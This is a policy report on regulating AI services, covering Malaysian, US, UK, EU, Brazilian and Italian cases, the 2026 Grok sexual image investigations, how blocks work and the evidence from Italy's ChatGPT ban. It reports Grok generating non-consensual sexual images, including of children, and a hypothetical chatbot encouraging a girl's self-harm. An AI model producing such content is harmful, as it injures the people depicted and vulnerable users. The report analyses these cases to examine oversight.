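Section 233 of Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 makes it an offence to send obscene, indecent, false, menacing or grossly offensive content over a network with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone. Section 211 contains a similar offence for people who provide content. A 2025 amendment raised the maximum fine under section 233 tenfold, to 500,000 ringgit. Neither offence depends on how the content was made, so sending a fake sexual image of a colleague can be as criminal as sending a real photograph.

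These offences apply mainly to the person who sends the image. The regulator can reach the AI service through section 263, which requires licensed operators to help prevent offences when the regulator asks them in writing. The regulator can therefore ask internet providers to block a service that people are using to commit these offences, even if the service has no Malaysian licence.

This legal basis has weaknesses. The Act states that nothing in it permits censorship of the internet. The offence also requires intent to harass, which usually lies with the user who asked for the picture, since the developer has never heard of the victim. The law gives the regulator a reason to block the service but doesn't set out what a developer must do to make it safe.

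Officials in both countries already had experience using such powers. In *Grok*, Trajano (2026) notes that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had previously blocked or restricted platforms over pornography, gambling and illegal sales. She argues that this experience explains how quickly they acted against Grok better than religious conservatism does, because other religious societies did not act as aggressively.

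### AI voices on the telephone in the United States

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Fortune (2024) reported that the calls appeared to come from the mobile phone of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run Biden's write-in campaign. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was responsible for the calls.

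The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, could apply the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC published a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act. Because the ruling only interpreted existing law, the FCC did not have to wait for Congress.

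The law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that AI voices in robocalls remain legal under the same restrictions as other artificial voices, although the FCC announced in a news release that it had made them illegal. A telemarketer, for example, needs the prior written consent of the person called, unless an exemption applies. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2024), this holds even if a human agent is on the line and controls the voice so that they seem to be speaking.

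The fines that followed rested on caller ID law, which would have applied equally if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, with one commissioner dissenting, under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits faking a caller's number to deceive people. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls onto the network, had given them the highest level of caller ID attestation, by which a phone company vouches that a caller may use the number shown. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine for this, then settled for $1 million. Inside Global Tech noted that the FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaching the 1991 law.

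The compliance guide *FCC AI Robocall Rules (FCC 24-17)* still listed the ruling as binding in its March 2026 update, but the ruling carries less weight in court than it did in 2024. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for at least $500 a call, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that district courts hearing such suits need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. A court could therefore decide for itself whether a cloned voice is "artificial", although the ordinary meaning of the word favours the FCC. In August 2024 the FCC also proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and a duty to disclose them. It is unclear whether the FCC has adopted either.

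### Online safety duties in the United Kingdom

The UK gave its telecom and broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, a further job under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires certain online services to assess how people could come to harm through them and to reduce that risk. It covers three kinds of service:

- User-to-user services, where people can share content with other users.
- Search services, which search more than one website or database.
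- Services that publish pornography, which must use highly effective age checks.

In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), Ofcom explained how the Online Safety Act can apply to chatbots. A chatbot that several people can talk to in a group is a user-to-user service, and so is a platform where people publish chatbots they have made for others to use. A chatbot that answers from live web results is a search service. Ofcom wrote the letter after users of one platform had made "virtual clones" of real people and dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

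If a company breaks its duties, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has already used the pornography rules on a chatbot. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* describes the investigation that Ofcom opened in early 2026 into Novi Ltd, which provides an AI companion.

### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

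The EU's counterpart is the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce most of it, and several countries, including Germany, gave the main role to their telecom regulator. The European Commission itself supervises the largest services, those that average at least 45 million users a month in the EU.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, such as those to minors, users' mental well-being, elections and public security. It must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Brandstätter and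 Tar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* that ChatGPT is the first standalone AI service the Commission directly supervises under the Act.

ChatGPT's DSA designation rests on its web search, which 159.1 million people in the EU use. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think that OpenAI may also have to assess the many conversations that involve no search, because the law extends the risk assessment to systems "related" to the service. They acknowledge that this argument could fail, and the Commission has not settled the question. Even if it fails, they expect that OpenAI will have to examine how it designs and trains the model, since this shapes the search answers.

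The Commission's own AI Office already supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act, so the Commission is not an accidental enforcer here. It is also the EU's executive rather than a telecom regulator, and it now holds both AI and communications powers over the same product. The case still shows how far communications law can reach, since a definition of search engines written before ChatGPT existed was broad enough to include it.

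### How a block works

Many of these laws lead, in the end, to a blocking order. When someone types a chatbot's web address, their device first asks a directory, usually run by their internet provider, for the numerical address of the site's server. It then connects to that number. Internet providers can interfere at either step:

- **Filtering by domain name.** The provider's directory gives no answer for the site or sends people to a warning page. This is cheap and affects only the named site. Users can evade it in a minute or two by setting their device to use a foreign directory.
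- **Filtering by numerical address.** The provider's equipment drops all traffic to the server, so changing the directory doesn't help. But unrelated websites often share an address, and a block can cut them off as well. The service can also move to a new address.

Some providers also read the site's name in the opening message of a connection, which is often unencrypted. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around all these filters by encrypting the user's traffic and sending it to a server in another country, which then connects to the chatbot. The provider sees only a connection to the VPN.

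App stores are another point of control. Apple or Google can remove an app from one country's store, but people who already have it can usually keep using it, as they did in South Korea when DeepSeek withdrew its app. Others can switch their store account to another country, install an Android app from a file, or use the chatbot's website.

An AI company can block users in a country, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023. It usually judges location from the user's IP address, which a VPN disguises. A company that also checks phone numbers or payment cards is harder to fool. The company can also switch off one function and leave the rest running, which an internet provider cannot easily do. After the Grok scandal, X said it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where this is illegal, according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation 'remains ongoing' as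 X claims to have restricted Grok use*. Both measures depend on the company's cooperation.

No block reaches downloaded copies of a model, or other companies' products built on it.

How easily a regulator can impose these measures depends on the law. Indonesia's ministry can order a block itself, but Ofcom has to apply to a court, which can require broadband providers to block a site or other firms to stop providing services to it. Ofcom (2026) said the bar for blocking is high and that it did not expect to apply routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression.

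### A conversation that nobody else sees

Suppose a 15-year-old girl in Leeds tells a chatbot in a private chat that she wants to hurt herself, and it encourages her. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom's power over that reply depends on where the words came from. The Act applies if the chatbot drew them from a web search, because they are then search content. It also applies if another user made the chatbot and published it on a platform, because the words then count as user-generated content. If the company's own chatbot produced them from its model without a search, the duties on illegal and harmful content do not apply. They would apply if she posted the reply on a social network, as they do to anything else a user posts.

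According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with itself, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even if a chatbot meets one of the three criteria for coverage, the Act does not cover everything it produces. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over Grok's sexual images, which users had shared on the social network, but not the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. A user who asked a private chatbot for such an image could therefore commit a crime even though the company had no duties to Ofcom.

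Other communications laws treat the girl's conversation differently.

| Law | What triggers it | Does it cover the private reply? |
|---|---|---|
| **Indonesia's registration rules** | Offering an online service to people in Indonesia | Yes, if the content is prohibited, because the duties do not depend on an audience |
| **Malaysia's 1998 Act** | Sending prohibited content with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass | Probably not, because it is hard to show that anyone had this intent |
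| **US rules on calls** | Making a call with an artificial voice | No, and not even if she had rung a voice chatbot, because she would have placed the call |
| **EU Digital Services Act** | For ChatGPT, its search function | Unsettled if ChatGPT did not search |

The gap matters more as it becomes common to use chatbots for company. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of adults use them, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship. A regulator is also least likely to learn of harm without a complaint when it happens in a private conversation.

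### Has the UK closed the gap?

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets a UK minister amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit serious offences. The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, including foreign services with links to the UK. The regulations could give these services the same duties on illegal content as social networks and let Ofcom investigate and fine them. By 8 December 2026 the government had not made any such regulations, so the Act had placed no new duties on chatbots.

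On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. It proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), and asks how to close the gap rather than whether to. The services under discussion include image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Ofcom would then become a designated authority for chatbots.

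The regulations would probably cover the reply to the girl in Leeds, because encouraging serious self-harm is a crime. They may not cover a chatbot that gives her tips on extreme dieting, because such tips are often legal. The Online Safety Act makes social networks protect children from such content, but the new power covers only illegal content and serious offences. The government could deal with some of this under a separate 2026 law on children's well-being, which, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, lets it require specified internet services to restrict children's access.

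A model that someone runs on their own computer would also stay outside Ofcom's powers, since it is not an internet service. The Crime and Policing Act makes it an offence to make or supply generators of child sexual abuse images, including models optimised to produce them, but the police and prosecutors enforce that offence. It appears not to cover a general image model that can produce such images but was not optimised to do so.

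## The Grok image cases of 2026 compared

On 14 October 2026, nine months after it began investigating X over sexual images made with Grok, Ofcom reported that it was still gathering evidence and had not reached a provisional decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records one correction by X, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. In certain circumstances, accounts that had not passed an age check could open pornography behind X's age gate, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, without making findings on them. It continued to investigate X's duties on illegal content, including child sexual abuse images and intimate images shared without consent.

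Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access by early February. Seven authorities in six countries, along with the European Commission, took formal steps over the same images between 3 January and 16 February. Their powers are therefore easier to compare here than in cases such as Iruda and DeepSeek, which had little in common. Speed and reach can be compared better than effect, because the authorities were watching one another and X was responding to all of them at once.

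### The images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on X could ask Grok's account to undress the person in a photograph, and the result appeared publicly. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos posted online were enough. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that children were among the victims and that some images showed them in sexual positions or suffering physical harm. People also made sexual deepfakes with Grok's own website and app, which were separate from X.

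Nobody knows exactly how many images there were. Decision Marketing's *ICO wades into Grok AI row with data protection probe* gives 3 million images of women and girls in 11 days, and Vergnolle reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated both figures from a sample. Brazil's ANPD cited an estimate of one sexual image a minute over a single day, whereas 3 million in 11 days is about 190 a minute. The two estimates presumably define a sexual image differently or cover different parts of X.

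| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sends X and xAI a notice |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X |
| 7 January | The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says it has contacted X and xAI |
| 8 January | The MCMC sends a second notice |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation into X |
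| 15 January | Ofcom reports that X has limited the Grok account; the Philippines announces a ban |
| 20 January | Three Brazilian bodies send X a joint recommendation |
| By 23 January | The Philippines and Malaysia restore access |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation into X |
| 1 February | Indonesia restores access, with conditions |
| 3 February | The ICO opens investigations into X and xAI |
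| 11 February | The Brazilian bodies give X five days to comply |
| 16 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opens an inquiry into X and announces it the next day |

### How the blocks began and ended

The MCMC sent the companies two notices demanding safeguards before it blocked Grok. It found that their replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The MCMC considered this inadequate because such reports come after an image is public, so it restricted access until the companies added effective protection. Indonesia's communications ministry had acted a day earlier. Both regulators used existing powers over online content, Indonesia's from its registration rules and Malaysia's from its network offences.

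The Philippine ban came from the government's cybercrime coordinating centre, which relies on the telecom regulator to pass blocks on to network operators. The centre announced the ban on the day Ofcom reported X's new limits on Grok, so X's announcement was evidently not enough for the Philippine authorities.

All three countries restored access after hearing from the companies. The Philippines lifted its ban after about a week, once xAI had promised to fix its image tools. Malaysia ended its 12-day block on 23 January, after X reported extra safeguards. Indonesia ended its block after 22 days, once X had sent a letter setting out the steps it was taking, but the ministry could block Grok again if it found further violations. It is unclear how far any of the three countries tested the changes themselves.

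The blocks also did not cover the Grok account on X, where most of the scandal had happened. An internet provider can block Grok's own website, but to block the account it would have had to block the whole social network, and none of the three governments did that.

### What X and xAI changed

Elon Musk first responded that critics wanted "any excuse for censorship", Decision Marketing reports. On 9 January X let only paying subscribers request images from the Grok account, but this did not limit what Grok would draw. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had stopped the account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this in an update to its launch notice but continued its investigation.

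X also promised to "geoblock" such images in countries where making them is illegal, so users in countries without such a law could still get them.

X said it had deleted thousands of posts, according to Firstpost. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found in June that Grok's platform still hosted explicit AI-generated images of famous women. All three blocks had ended by then. Indonesia's condition gave the ministry grounds to act again if the images broke its rules, but there is no sign that the ministry did so.

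It is hard to say which authority brought about the January changes. X announced its main limits within five days of the Indonesian block, the Malaysian block and Ofcom's investigation, while several other governments were threatening action. The blocks and the risk of a British fine may both have contributed.

### The British and European investigations

Ofcom started almost as quickly as the countries that blocked Grok. It contacted X two days after the first Malaysian notice and opened its case one day after the Malaysian block. The following week it sent X legally binding requests for information. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would use their own accounts and devices to test X and the Grok account on X in February and March.

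Ofcom is slower than Indonesia because it has more to prove. Indonesia needed little more than the publicly visible images to justify its block. Ofcom has to show that X failed to assess the risk properly or did too little to reduce it, so it needs internal records of what X knew and which safeguards it considered. If the evidence is strong enough, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let X reply in full before making a final decision. In February it said that such cases typically take months and that a fair process helps its decisions to "stick". Other regulators have reason to take fair process seriously now that the Rome court has annulled the Garante's fine on OpenAI.

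The ICO's investigation is wider than Ofcom's because it covers xAI as well as X. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether Grok edits it on X or in a separate app. ICO (2026) says the office will examine the companies' legal bases, Grok's technical design, and the safeguards in its development and use. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

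The investigation was still going on in October. In 2025 the ICO had picked eleven developers of large models, including xAI, for close supervision, but it paused its supervision of xAI when it opened the formal case. The other ten have since changed their data practices or promised to, Stan reports. So the developer that prompted the most serious concern is the only one of the eleven with no agreed changes from that programme. The ICO may still get more from xAI through a binding decision, but the public has to wait for it.

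Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened its inquiry after several weeks of talks with X. As X's lead authority, it is investigating on behalf of people across the EU and the European Economic Area. It is checking whether X complied with Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 of the GDPR, which cover the basic principles, the legal basis for processing, data protection by design and impact assessments. The DPC could find a breach of the last two even if X stopped the images quickly, because they concern what X did before it offered the feature. The DPC has not announced a decision.

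Its informal work has moved faster. In November it asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The request did not concern the sexual images, and it was easier to meet. X only had to stop using one source of data, while the inquiry has to establish whether X's past conduct was lawful.

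The European Commission's case under the Digital Services Act was still undecided on 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act mentioned Grok. In her view, every version of Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed it. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse images a "low risk item".

That week an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed the ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. Her doubt is reasonable about X, but a small undressing app that shares nothing publicly would fall outside the Commission's supervision of large platforms, and the new ban can help there.

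### Brazil's joint order

Staff at Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, started testing Grok on 9 January, after the first press reports. Complaints followed from federal deputy Erika Hilton, the consumer association Idec, the children's organisation Instituto Alana and a department of the president's office.

ANPD (2026), a technical note, explains that an image that refers to an identifiable person is personal data even if a machine invented it, so generating it is a form of processing under privacy law. Where this involves biometric data, the stricter rules on sensitive data apply, and the ANPD saw no legal basis that could satisfy them. People had also not put their ordinary photographs online to supply material for sexual images. X's terms had banned such images since 2019 and 2020, before Grok existed, so users could expect that X's own tool would not make them.

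The ANPD also addressed the argument that the fault lay with the users who typed the requests. It accepted that users took the initiative, but reasoned that X could not claim to be neutral, because the harmful image could exist only if the model processed the victim's data, and X had deliberately built the model into its network. The same reasoning protects people who have never had an X account.

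On 20 January the ANPD joined the federal prosecutors (the MPF) and the national consumer secretariat, Senacon, in a recommendation to X. Each body cited its own legal powers, so they did not have to settle whether the images were mainly a privacy, consumer or criminal matter. According to IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil*, they asked X to stop generating the images immediately and gave it 30 days to set up ways to find and remove those in circulation.

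X admitted weaknesses in Grok, but according to *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026), it argued that its Brazilian subsidiary, its parent X Corp and xAI were separate companies, and that the Grok account was like any other user's. If the authorities had accepted this, X would have been responsible only for moderating Grok's posts. The argument is weak because, unlike other users' accounts, Grok's is run by the company and responds to requests from everyone else.

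On 11 February the three bodies told X that its measures were insufficient. X had not supplied evidence that they worked, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat*. The bodies ordered X to prevent the images at once and gave it five days before they would seek fines or go to court, Firstpost reported. It is unclear whether X complied or paid anything. The ANPD's later monitoring of AI services and app stores also covers how they prevent non-consensual intimate images, according to an operational plan the Brazilian government published.

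### The cases side by side

The table gives the number of days from 1 January 2026, when reports of the images were spreading, to each authority's first formal step. Informal requests for information do not count as formal steps.

| Authority | Ground of jurisdiction | Remedy | Days to first formal step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indonesia's communications ministry** | Rules for online services offered to the public | Block | 9 | Lifted on 1 February; the ministry can block again |
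| **Malaysia's MCMC** | Offences over a network | Notices, then a block | 2 (block after 10) | Lifted on 23 January |
| **Philippine cybercrime centre** | Cybercrime law | Block | 14 | Lifted after about a week |
| **Ofcom (UK)** | X lets users share content with one another | Investigation, possible fine | 11 | Open; limited to illegal content since October |
| **ICO (UK)** | Personal data in photographs | Investigation, possible fine | 33 | Open when last reported, in October |
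| **DPC (Ireland)** | Personal data; GDPR Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 | Inquiry, possible fine or order | 46 | No decision announced |
| **ANPD (Brazil), with prosecutors and Senacon** | Personal data, consumer law and prosecutors' powers | Recommendation, then an order | 19 (order after 41) | Outcome unclear |
| **European Commission** | X is a very large online platform | Investigation, possible fine | 25 | Undecided |

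Telecom and content authorities acted before the data protection authorities. The type of law does not fully explain the difference, because privacy regulators can also act within days by issuing emergency orders. The ANPD took six days to stop Meta's AI training in 2024, and the Garante took ten to stop ChatGPT in 2023. None of the three data protection authorities issued an emergency order in the Grok cases. The ANPD began with a recommendation, and the British and Irish authorities opened investigations after X had announced its limits, when an emergency was harder to argue.

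The authorities also had power over different parts of Grok. The three blocks covered Grok's own site but not its account on X. Ofcom can pursue X, but not the creation of illegal images on the separate site. Ireland's inquiry also concerns images that Grok created and published on X. If xAI has no establishment of its own in the EU, the one-stop-shop would not apply, and any national authority there could take up the separate app.

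Data protection law was the only ground that clearly covered both, as the ICO's two investigations show. But it may not cover a Grok-generated sexual image of a child who does not exist and resembles no real person, because such an image may not involve any identifiable person's data. Ofcom can still treat the image as illegal content, and the MCMC can treat it as obscene content.

### Did anyone examine the model?

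No authority has published an examination of Grok's weights or training images. In the tests they have described, authorities examined the service only from outside.

The ANPD ran its own tests on free versions of the assistant between 9 and 16 January, using pictures of a colleague and none of children. In the first test, on Grok's website, the testers asked for explicit nude images of a particular person without uploading a photograph. Grok generated images but blurred them and blocked downloads. When asked to remove the blur, it refused and replied that it could not make sexual images based on public figures. It also refused to make them of fictional people.

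This suggests that the safeguard was applied after the model had made the picture, although the testers could not see what was under the blur. X was also changing Grok that week, so the same request might have had a different result a few days earlier or later. Ofcom's test in February and March had a similar limit. Researchers with ordinary accounts can record what Grok refuses, but they cannot tell whether the model has lost the ability to make the image or a filter is hiding it.

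The ICO has promised to go furthest, since it intends to analyse the design choices and safeguards in the model's development. It has not published any findings.

Two regulators were looking at Grok's training before the scandal. Brazil's ANPD has had a case since 2024 on whether X could lawfully use its users' data to train Grok. Ireland opened a similar inquiry in April 2025, after going to court over the same posts the year before. In the Brazilian case, X described text-only measures against problems such as memorised data and inappropriate answers, and said its security team rated the overall risk as minimal. X gave regulators in Brazil and the EU reassuring assessments of risks that soon proved serious, and neither assessment covered the images.

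Both of those cases are about permission to use people's posts. No regulator has published an answer to the separate question of whether the training material included sexual images of children. If it did, that could help explain what Grok was able to draw. Hilton's complaint to the ANPD accused X of failing to remove abusive images from that material, and Vergnolle mentions an accusation that xAI trained the model on child sexual abuse images.

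American courts may obtain that evidence first. On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). They rely on harm to consumers, so they do not need to show that Grok handled personal data or provided a communications service. They claim that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, and that these choices led to the spread of the images (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). If the cases proceed, the states can demand internal documents about how xAI built and tested Grok.

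## What fines, blocks and deletion orders achieve

A regulator's action against an AI company may lead only to a rewritten privacy notice, or it may change the service in one country, change it for every user, or affect the model itself. The main remedies so far differ a good deal in their effects.

| Remedy | Example | What changed | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine** | OpenAI, Italy, 2024 | Nothing; OpenAI did not pay, and a court annulled the fine | Nowhere |
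| **Recommendation to correct documents** | DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | A privacy policy in Korean | One country |
| **Conditions for resuming a service** | ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Privacy notice, training opt-out, age check | Partly across Europe |
| **Block** | Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Access to Grok's own site, for 12 days | One country |
| **Halt to training** | X, Ireland, 2024 | The posts from which Grok could learn | Wherever people use Grok |
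| **Deletion order** | Alipay, South Korea, 2025 | The model, if Alipay obeyed | Everywhere |

### Fines against revenue

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI did not publish its accounts at the time, but if its turnover was €1 billion, the maximum would have been €40 million and the actual fine would have equalled about five and a half days' revenue. The Cross-Border Data Forum still questioned whether the fine was proportionate, because it was close to the €20 million penalty on Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance.

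Apple's public accounts allow a firmer calculation. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy commission fined Apple 2.4 billion won ($1.68 million) for not telling users that Alipay was processing their payment data (PIPC (2025)). Apple's sales in its 2024 financial year were $391 billion, so it took in the amount of the fine in a little over two minutes. South Korea's maximum fine, 3% of total turnover, would be more than $11 billion, although the commission can exclude revenue unrelated to the violation, and a missing disclosure would hardly justify the maximum.

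Fines this small cannot deter a large company by cost alone. The Garante's emergency order led to the 2023 changes to ChatGPT, eighteen months before the fine. The changes also applied outside Italy. When the service returned, the Garante announced more rights for "European users and non-users".

### Italy's ChatGPT ban as an experiment

OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT with almost no warning, while people in neighbouring countries kept their access. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event split similar people into two groups, much as a researcher would in a trial.

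Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Their main measure was whether someone produced anything on public GitHub projects on a given day. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything that influenced all four countries alike.

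The ban had no significant effect on overall output. On an average day 23% of users produced something, and the estimated change for Italians was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Less experienced users (those with accounts created in 2017 or later) became about 10% more likely to produce something in the two working days after the ban, but this gain then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before, and weak evidence suggests they closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks).

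The researchers favor the explanation that ChatGPT gave beginners faulty code that they were slow to find and fix, but they also consider that it may have distracted them. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not show who was using ChatGPT.

The 2024 paper replaces a 2023 version that had a very different main result. In that version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. The sample was 8,193 users, but the 50% figure covers only software releases by those who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Only about 2.4% of them published a release on a given day, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points amounted to half. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change. The 50% figure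 is therefore a poor estimate of the ban's effect on output.

Both versions include the same evidence on evasion. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher, on Google's relative scale, than the researchers' model predicted from other EU countries. Over the week, the gap averaged about 21 points. The number of Italians using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9%. These entry points are harder for websites to detect. Use of the ordinary ones hardly changed. The researchers had no daily figures for VPN use, and people who search for a VPN don't always use one, so nobody knows what share of Italian users got back in.

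In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied share prices during Italy's ChatGPT ban. They sorted listed Italian firms by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or assist with, then matched them with European firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries. The more exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than the less exposed ones, and smaller and newer firms suffered most. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

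A loss of 9% seems too large for four weeks without a chatbot that had existed for four months. If investors had been reacting only to the loss of ChatGPT, the shares should have recovered when it came back, but the researchers found no notable recovery in the following two months. They suggest that the ban had damaged confidence in these firms' prospects, perhaps because investors expected more regulation. In that case the loss mostly reflects fear of future restrictions. The researchers also found that exposed firms had not reacted in the same way when a rating agency lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022, which makes general nervousness about Italy a less likely explanation. Other bad news for these firms in April 2023 could still have contributed.

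More direct evidence of lost use comes from financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a peer-reviewed article by the same team, used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms.

### What four weeks in one country can show

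These studies show that suddenly losing one chatbot did not stop Italian programmers from working, that many people looked for a way round the ban within a working day, and that the effects varied a lot between groups. They provide little evidence about the effects of a lasting ban. The GitHub comparison covers only public projects over four working days before Easter. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool designed for code. Workers and companies now rely on AI much more, so a similar ban could be more disruptive, though people would also have more alternatives.

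Neither team measured any benefit. The Garante acted to protect people's data, and no study has estimated how many Italians' conversations stayed out of OpenAI's systems in April 2023 or what that was worth to them. Researchers also cannot use a temporary ban to measure what people lose when products arrive late or never. Euronews' *Le norme sulla privacy frenano il lancio degli LLM in Europa* (2026) reports a study that found data protection rules were slowing the launch of language models in Europe.

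### DeepSeek and the limits of blocking

OpenAI carried out the Italian order itself. DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Italian app stores in January 2025, but people who already had the app could still use it, and the website stayed open. The Garante had no legal power to make internet providers block the site, as Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. Italian law allows such blocks for pirated football and illegal betting, but not for privacy breaches. The Garante wrote to an association of providers that does not include the biggest ones, but its members had no duty to block the site and did not do so. The Garante then considered asking Parliament for a new power.

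Italians could still use DeepSeek's website at the end of 2025. Officials of Italy's competition authority recorded a conversation with it on 10 December, more than ten months after the Garante's order, so the Cross-Border Data Forum's description of DeepSeek as effectively excluded from Italy is too strong. Six days later the authority approved a set of promises from DeepSeek to its Italian users, which included displaying a permanent warning in Italian that answers may be inaccurate and translating its terms of use (AGCM (2025)). The competition authority was therefore negotiating how DeepSeek should address Italians after the Garante had ordered it to stop handling their data.

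The competition authority got one promise that goes beyond warnings. DeepSeek said it would reduce false answers by filtering its training data, training its models further on specialised questions and answers, and giving them access to current sources. Better models would benefit users everywhere. But the promise includes no target, so it would be hard to show that DeepSeek had broken it.

Italy's telecom regulator, AGCom, may have a stronger basis for acting. It told the competition authority that DeepSeek works as a search engine and falls under the Digital Services Act. The competition authority disagreed, because DeepSeek searches the web only when a user turns on web search, and even then not for every question.

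Even a complete block would leave the published weights available. A hospital in Turin could download them from a foreign site, or get them from someone who already had a copy, and run the model on its own computers. This might ease the Garante's main concern, since patients' details would stay in the hospital instead of going to servers in China. The hospital would be the controller, and the Garante could inspect it like any other. But any personal data the model memorised in training would come with the weights.

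### Orders to delete a model

A company that erases unlawfully obtained data can keep the model it trained on that data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, therefore began requiring companies to destroy the models as well. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data by deception and used it to target political advertising. The FTC ordered the company to delete any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from that data.

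In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo storage app, 90 days to delete the face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures after misleading them about the practice. The company, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Similar orders followed over children's data in a weight-loss app, customers' videos from Ring cameras, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's face recognition system, which had wrongly identified customers as criminals. The Ring order made an exception where deletion was technically infeasible.

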